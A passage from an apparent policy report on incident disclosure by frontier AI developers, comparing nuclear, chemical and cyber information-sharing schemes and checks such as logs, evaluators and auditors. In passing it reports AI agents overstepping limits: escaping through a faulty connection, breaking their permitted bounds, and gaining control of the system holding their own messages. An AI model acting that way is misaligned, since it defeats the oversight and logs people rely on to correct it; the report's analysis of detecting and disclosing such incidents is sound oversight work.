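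The two positions may be compatible, since Anthropic could believe that cooperation is probably legal and still want certainty before it starts. Whether cooperation is legal may also depend on what the companies plan to do. A report that an agent escaped through a faulty connection contains no information about prices or release dates, whereas an agreement to slow development would restrict competition far more directly. The companies were discussing standards and joint safety work in general, so their disagreement doesn't show that either feared a lawsuit over incident reports.

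The Frontier Model Forum's channel already operates with antitrust safeguards, which suggests that antitrust law does not prevent simple warnings, although legal uncertainty did limit what companies shared about copied models. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Claims Journal reports that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill but had little chance of passing before the end of the year. With such an exemption, companies could no longer plausibly cite antitrust law as a reason for withholding this information, even if few of them needed the exemption to share it.

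### Five ways to mislead without lying

The disclosure models assume that whatever a company publishes is true. Even a developer that never tells a lie can mislead a neutral body in several ways:

- Silence means that the developer knows about an event and reports nothing.
- Delay means that it reports only after the information has lost much of its value.
- A narrow definition lets it decide that the event did not count.
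- A favourable explanation admits the event but blames a harmless or outside cause.
- Failure to look means that it never learns of the event.

An outsider may find it hard to tell why a developer withheld, delayed or softened a report. OpenAI's late notice to the Australian government, for example, could have resulted from a failure to look, deliberate delay or a long argument about definitions, and each would need a different remedy.

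Some delay is honest, because a company needs time to find out what happened. *Not Only What But also When* models another reason to wait. A company that may learn more later has to consider that future news when deciding whether to disclose what it already knows. A drug company awaiting another trial result is in this position. So is Alder, if it discovers the unsent message on Monday and expects to finish a repair on Friday. Alder would rather report a solved problem than an open one, but if it waits, Birch may run the same test on Wednesday without a warning.

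Narrow definitions are especially tempting where rules use words such as "significant". The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will interpret vague criteria differently, which makes their reports hard to compare. But an event can fall just outside precise criteria. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that regulators should read the Act's reporting duty in light of its purpose, because otherwise incidents like the Hugging Face breach may go unreported.

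Favourable explanations are the hardest to deal with because a log can prove that a model published harmful software, but not why. Anthropic tested its first explanation and withdrew it, but a company can stop investigating once it has an explanation it likes. Meta blamed its contractor's settings, and outsiders cannot tell whether its model would have behaved well with the right settings.

### What each check can catch

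The table gives a rough judgement of how well five checks would work against each kind of misreporting.

| Check | Silence | Delay | Narrow definition | Favourable explanation | Failure to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log retention | Little on its own | Good | Some | Good | Little |
| Embedded evaluators | Good, if free to speak | Good | Good | Good | Some |
| Auditors | Some | Little | Good | Some | Good |
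| Victims' reports | Good for harm they notice | Good | Some | Little | Some |
| Protected employee reporting | Good | Good | Good | Some | Some |

Most of the other checks depend on logs. Hoefer notes that the federal practices of October 2026 call for tamper-resistant logs. In the Hugging Face case, agents gained control of the system that held their own messages, so a developer should store logs where neither the agents nor the team under investigation can alter them. But keeping logs achieves little if nobody reads them, as Anthropic's long-unnoticed breach showed. Keeping logs also gives plaintiffs more documents to request, so a company that chooses its own retention period has a reason to make it short. A minimum period set by law or a membership agreement would prevent that.

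Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and can see problems as they arise. In September Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in bringing in independent evaluators, according to Business Today. In Dye's model, they would make silence less attractive because outsiders would be more likely to learn that the developer knew something. This works only if the evaluators are allowed to tell someone. An evaluator who needs the developer's permission to speak, or who sees only the weeks the developer selects, falsely reassures outsiders. At a minimum, the evaluators' contract should let them tell the neutral body that an unreported incident exists, even if they can't give the details.

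Auditors visit less often, so they are unlikely to catch a delay of a few weeks. They are better at checking whether a company applies its definitions consistently. An auditor could randomly sample closed bug reports and count how many described an agent breaking its limits. She could also place a harmless imitation of a breach in the logs and time how long the company took to notice it. This would be a more direct test of whether the company looks for breaches than reading its written policies.

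Wei and Heim caution that audits before release may not prevent every incident, since models can show unexpected abilities afterwards. The company also usually pays its auditor. Dranove and Jin's (2010) survey, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, examines whether certifiers report accurately, and the same doubt would apply to an AI auditor that wants to keep its clients.

Victims have the strongest motive to report. Arnold and Llerena, in a commentary calling for better information-sharing requirements, recount that Hugging Face spoke up before OpenAI did. But victims can report only what they notice, and a near miss has no victim to report it. A neutral body could help by accepting reports from companies that see a suspicious agent but don't know whose it is, then asking each developer to search for matching activity.

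Employees are the only people on the list who are likely to know about a near miss such as Alder's before anyone outside asks. They may also know that a manager chose the narrower definition or that nobody reads the logs. An employee who reports risks her job, and before a public offering she may also hold shares that would lose value if the news got out. Many employees of frontier developers signed the open letter about slowing AI development, but signing a letter alongside one's chief executive takes less courage than reporting one's own team.

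An employee's report can be useful without including any secrets. She could tell the neutral body only that Alder has an unreported event from a certain week, and the body could then ask Alder for the logs. Suppose an evaluator and an employee channel each have a 30% chance of revealing that a silent developer knows its record. In the earlier example, either check alone would reduce the withheld share from the worst 33% to the worst 28%. If the two work independently, there is a 51% chance that at least one reveals this, and the withheld share falls to about the worst 23%. Having both would help less if the evaluator learned of problems only from the same employees.

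## What made rivals in other industries report and comply?

US nuclear operators founded a body to inspect and rank their own plants, with the backing of a powerful regulator. Chemical companies adopted a detailed code without real penalties, and those that joined seem to have cut pollution no faster than other companies. Companies that exchange data about cyberattacks have legal protection when they share it, but nobody makes them act on what they receive. Frontier AI developers could copy parts of all three arrangements, but they mostly lack a regulator like the nuclear one, which may have mattered most.

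### How nuclear operators came to rank each other

In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, they supported it because they recognised that one utility's actions affect all the others. In his 1994 study *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees considered the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

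The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists INPO's four main programmes: evaluating plants and company offices on site, accrediting training, analysing events and circulating information about them, and helping members that need it. The work on events is the closest to an AI warning scheme. If a valve sticks at one plant, INPO can warn other plants with the same valve, and its evaluators can later check on site whether those plants have inspected it. An AI body with no right to visit Birch would have to rely on Birch's own account of how it had responded to a warning.

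The utilities oversee INPO but gave it the authority to press any of them to change. Each utility is still solely responsible for running its plants safely, so INPO has to influence its managers. Some of that influence comes from other executives. At INPO's annual conference for senior managers, the chief executives meet in a closed session and see a ranking from best to worst performer, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The executive at the bottom has to face colleagues whose companies would suffer if her plant had an accident.

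Insurance adds some financial pressure, because the utilities' mutual insurer takes INPO's assessments into account. The regulator, the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", probably adds more. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the chemical industry published by King and Lenox in about 2000, notes that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

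NASA's aviation scheme keeps ordinary reports away from the regulator, whereas a utility that is open with INPO takes some risk that the NRC will hear about its problems. But with only two such cases in about 20 years, a utility could reasonably expect INPO to go to the NRC only if the utility refused to improve.

### What outsiders cannot tell about INPO

People who live near a plant don't see the ranking from the closed session. Secrecy may make managers more honest, but it also keeps the public from judging whether INPO is too lenient with its members. The NRC partly makes up for this by inspecting the same plants and publishing its own analyses of close calls. An AI body that copied INPO's secrecy would have no similar public check, because no regulator routinely inspects developers' closed tests.

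It is also hard to say how much of the industry's improvement INPO caused. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's lobby group NEI, describes 20 years of steady gains in safety and reliability. It credits INPO, the NRC, the utilities' own safety culture and a change in how the NRC regulates. These all operated at the same time, so the overall trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

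Researchers also lack a good comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that almost every company in a concentrated industry tends to join a self-regulation scheme at the same time, which leaves no similar companies outside the scheme to compare with the members. Later researchers would have the same difficulty if all the frontier developers joined an AI body in the same month.

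INPO's reach also depends on who runs nuclear plants. INPO's Jeff Place told the American Nuclear Society that many industry newcomers belong to INPO's supplier programme, but that INPO had barely communicated with some new reactor vendors, many of them developing very small reactors (ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026)). An accident at one of these companies could still damage the reputation of every INPO member.

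### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main US trade association responded in October 1989 with a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, and required all its members to take part.

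Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy, out of control or inherently unsafe. Frontier AI arguably met that description by late 2026. But a company that joins a scheme to repair its reputation may care more about being seen to take part than about reducing the hazard.

Responsible Care had six codes with over 100 management practices, but they did not specify results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently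 ignored the codes, but by the time of the study it had never done so.

The association did use peer pressure. It held thousands of meetings and other forums a year, and considered embarrassment in front of other companies its most effective tool. So INPO's ranking session alone cannot explain why nuclear operators seem to have responded better.

King and Lenox tested whether informal pressure, without sanctions, was enough to make companies in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program cut their emissions. US plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit.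 They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began. They also improved more slowly than non-members in a comparison that allowed for size, public visibility and existing pollution. In a second comparison, of changes within each company, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this was a weak test because it depended on the few companies that joined or left. Neither comparison gave any sign that membership sped up improvement.

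After 1990, progress in cutting emissions sped up only among chemical companies outside Responsible Care. The programme's supporters could still easily have presented the industry's record as a success, because its total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Likewise, if an AI body reported a fall in incidents across the industry, that would not show that its members had become more careful.

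### How much self-selection explains

Members chose to join, so they may have differed from other companies in ways that affected their pollution. Companies with the hardest problems may have joined to get help, and they would have improved slowly in any scheme. King and Lenox also suggest that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. Similarly, an AI developer that reports near misses more carefully would appear to have more of them.

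Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for self-selection by looking at a company's other plants. If Dow joined Responsible Care because of political pressure on its New Jersey plant, for example, its Louisiana plant would join too, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Their comparisons, across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, showed no average reduction in pollution relative to output, which they approximated by number of employees. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. The method assumes that improvements at one plant don't make it much cheaper to clean up another.

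The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The larger estimate also assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affects accidents only by leading companies to join, but such pressure could make managers more careful in general.

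If both results are right, one explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm outsiders. The AI break-ins of 2026 were more like emissions in this respect.

Responsible Care may have been better at protecting companies from each other's bad publicity. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to the others after a major crisis, and less once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. That protection benefits members but may weaken their reason to press a careless company to improve. If joining a common AI body protected Birch from the consequences of Alder's incidents, Birch would have less reason to care whether Alder followed warnings.

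King and Lenox describe a related danger, that a shared code acts as a smoke screen. Without the code, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. With it, careful and careless companies can both point to their membership.

### What independent certification changed

Responsible Care made certification by outside auditors mandatory from 2005, but the requirement seems to have had little effect on pollution. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions.

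*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents either. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could easily have missed a small improvement. It measured only the effect of adding certification, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that membership reduced accidents.

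The auditors may have been checking procedures when they should have checked results. A company can be certified for having a written procedure for reducing waste and still emit as much as before. Similarly, an auditor would learn more about Birch by picking ten past warnings and asking what it changed after each one than by confirming that it has an inbox for warnings and a manager responsible for it.

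### How cyber sharing depends on a law

In cybersecurity, sharing depends much more on legal protection. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, a membership organisation that collects reports of attacks and passes on warnings. The US government also runs Automated Indicator Sharing, through which companies and agencies exchange technical traces of attacks in a form that software can read. For example, one bank can report the internet address an attacker used, and another can block it without knowing which bank was attacked. Such a report is much easier to de-identify than the story of Alder's near miss.

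The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages these exchanges by limiting a company's liability for sharing, exempting the shared material from public-records requests and protecting legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. APPA, the trade group for publicly owned power utilities, says the act also provides antitrust protection. These provisions address several reasons a developer might withhold information.

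But the law covers signs of cyber threats and measures against them. Alder could probably use it to share traces of an attack on its own systems. Its claim to protection would be much weaker if it reported that its agent had written to the wrong supplier, since nobody had attacked anything. A report of a break-in by an agent might be partly covered, but an explanation of why the agent did it might not be.

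The protection has also been unreliable. The law expired on 1 October 2025 when Congress failed to renew it. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, then let it lapse briefly again before extending it to 30 September, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, but by early November the Senate had not begun to debate its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long renewal include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

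Short extensions may not persuade companies to start sharing again. When Congress first revived the law, Cybersecurity Dive reported that businesses that had stopped sharing might not resume with another expiry date so close. Thirty-five business associations asked Congress in November for the ten-year extension. They want their members protected from lawsuits, so their warnings about a lapse may be exaggerated. Still, a lawyer at Alder would be unwise to rely on a safe harbour that could expire within two months of the report.

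The law also gives a company no reason to act on the information it receives. This matters less for a bank, which loses its own money if it ignores a good warning, than for a developer whose agent might harm somebody else. The volume of shared data does not measure success, because one attack can produce thousands of technical traces and recipients may ignore them all.

### What the comparison can support

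The table compares the three arrangements with the position of frontier AI developers in late 2026.

| | INPO | Responsible Care | Cyber sharing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Fewer than in Responsible Care | 130 in 1990, 160 in 1996 | Many, across most industries | Six on the Frontier Model Forum's list |
| Direct competition | Reduced by regulation | Ordinary commercial competition | Varies by industry | Fierce |
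| Outside visibility | High for the NRC, low for the public | High for reported emissions | Low until a breach becomes known | Low for closed tests |
| Legal protection | Reports mostly stay within INPO; the NRC can still act | None specific to the programme | Limits on liability, antitrust and public-records protection | None specific to control incidents |
| Verification | INPO's own visits, with NRC inspections behind them | Self-assessment, then outside certification | No general check that recipients act | Mostly reviews that developers agree to |
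| Sanction | Peer ranking, insurance, referral to the NRC | Peer pressure; expulsion in theory | None for ignoring a warning | Few for ignoring a warning |
| Result | Better safety, but several possible causes | No clear gain on pollution; perhaps fewer accidents | Regular sharing, with doubts when the law lapses | Private sharing and late public disclosures |

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". The later evidence on certification fits this view, since outside checks without strong penalties seem to have changed little. But nuclear power also had fewer companies than chemicals, and regulation reduced competition between them. With so few industries to compare and so many differences between them, nobody can be sure that the regulator was decisive.

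Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, which should make it easier to notice who isn't contributing. In a small group, one member may also value the shared reputation enough to contribute more than its share. King and Lenox found that larger and better-known companies, and those that concentrated on chemicals, were more likely to join Responsible Care. By the same reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic should care more about AI's reputation than Google and Meta do, because Google and Meta have other large businesses. Google and Meta did stay out of the Paris call, but Google joined the talks on a standards body, so the pattern is weak.

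### Which levers frontier AI has

An AI body could easily hold a closed meeting like INPO's. It could rank developers by how quickly they respond to warnings and whether their repairs work, but not by their models' capabilities. The main difficulty is that a developer's salespeople would want to know if a rival came last. Nuclear utilities had less use for this information because they competed less. Members would need to agree not to use the ranking commercially, and even then some might not trust the others to keep the agreement.

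The regulator's role would be harder to copy. The EU can fine developers, but its reporting duties do not fully fit control incidents, and the American definitions backed by fines are narrower still. The export-control order of June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw its models but gave developers no clear standard to meet. INPO's practice suggests a narrower power for the body to refer a developer to a regulator for refusing to fix a confirmed fault, but never for reporting one. The regulator would also need its own right to inspect the developer, or the referral would carry little threat.

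Insurers could help if developers were liable for more of the harm their agents cause. In the earlier example, a delay would cost Birch $30 million but reduce its own expected losses by only $10 million. Suppose the law makes Birch pay $450 million, a quarter of outsiders' losses from an incident, and an insurer covers that liability. At a 5% risk of an incident, the insurer's expected cost is $22.5 million. If the insurer takes that amount off the premium when Birch delays, Birch saves $32.5 million in total, slightly more than the delay costs. If the premium is the same either way, Birch saves only $10 million by delaying, so it releases the agent on schedule.

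Insurance can therefore make a developer less careful if the premium doesn't depend on its conduct. To set a better premium, the insurer would need to know whether Birch follows warnings, and the neutral body could tell it with Birch's consent. The neutral body should not pass on Birch's near misses, because a developer that pays more after every report will soon stop reporting. The insurer also has little reason to care about losses that Birch can't be made to pay for.

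Cloud providers could threaten to withdraw the computing power that developers need. Losing it would hurt developers quickly, but the largest providers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop frontier models. Google could hardly judge whether to cut off a rival without a conflict of interest, and nobody would cut off Google. Amazon's part in the withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows how complicated these relationships can be. Cloud providers would be more useful for preserving logs and reporting suspicious agents than for punishing competitors.

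Large customers have fewer conflicts of interest. A bank or a government department could require in its contract that Birch belong to the neutral body, act on urgent warnings within a fixed time and let someone check that it did. The smoke screen in the chemical industry suggests that the last two conditions matter most. If customers ask only for a membership certificate, every developer will get one. Contracts work best for products that the customer already uses. A bank has little influence over tests of an unreleased model, although it could ask the developer to apply the same conditions to its internal tests.

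Expulsion is harder to use well. The chemical association's threat to expel members was weak partly because it never expelled any. Antitrust law may also limit how far competitors can punish one another, so an independent board should decide on expulsions. If a scheme with only five developers expelled one, it would lose that developer's reports, and the developer could keep selling its models unless the law, its insurer or its customers required membership.

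A suspended developer should also keep receiving urgent warnings, because the people its agents might harm have done nothing wrong. The body could instead withhold things the developer values but outsiders don't need, such as detailed analyses, reusable tests and a seat on the board. Aviation offers some support for this approach. Wei and Heim note that companies are more willing to take part in crash investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no regulatory power, because doing so gives them access to information about the crash.
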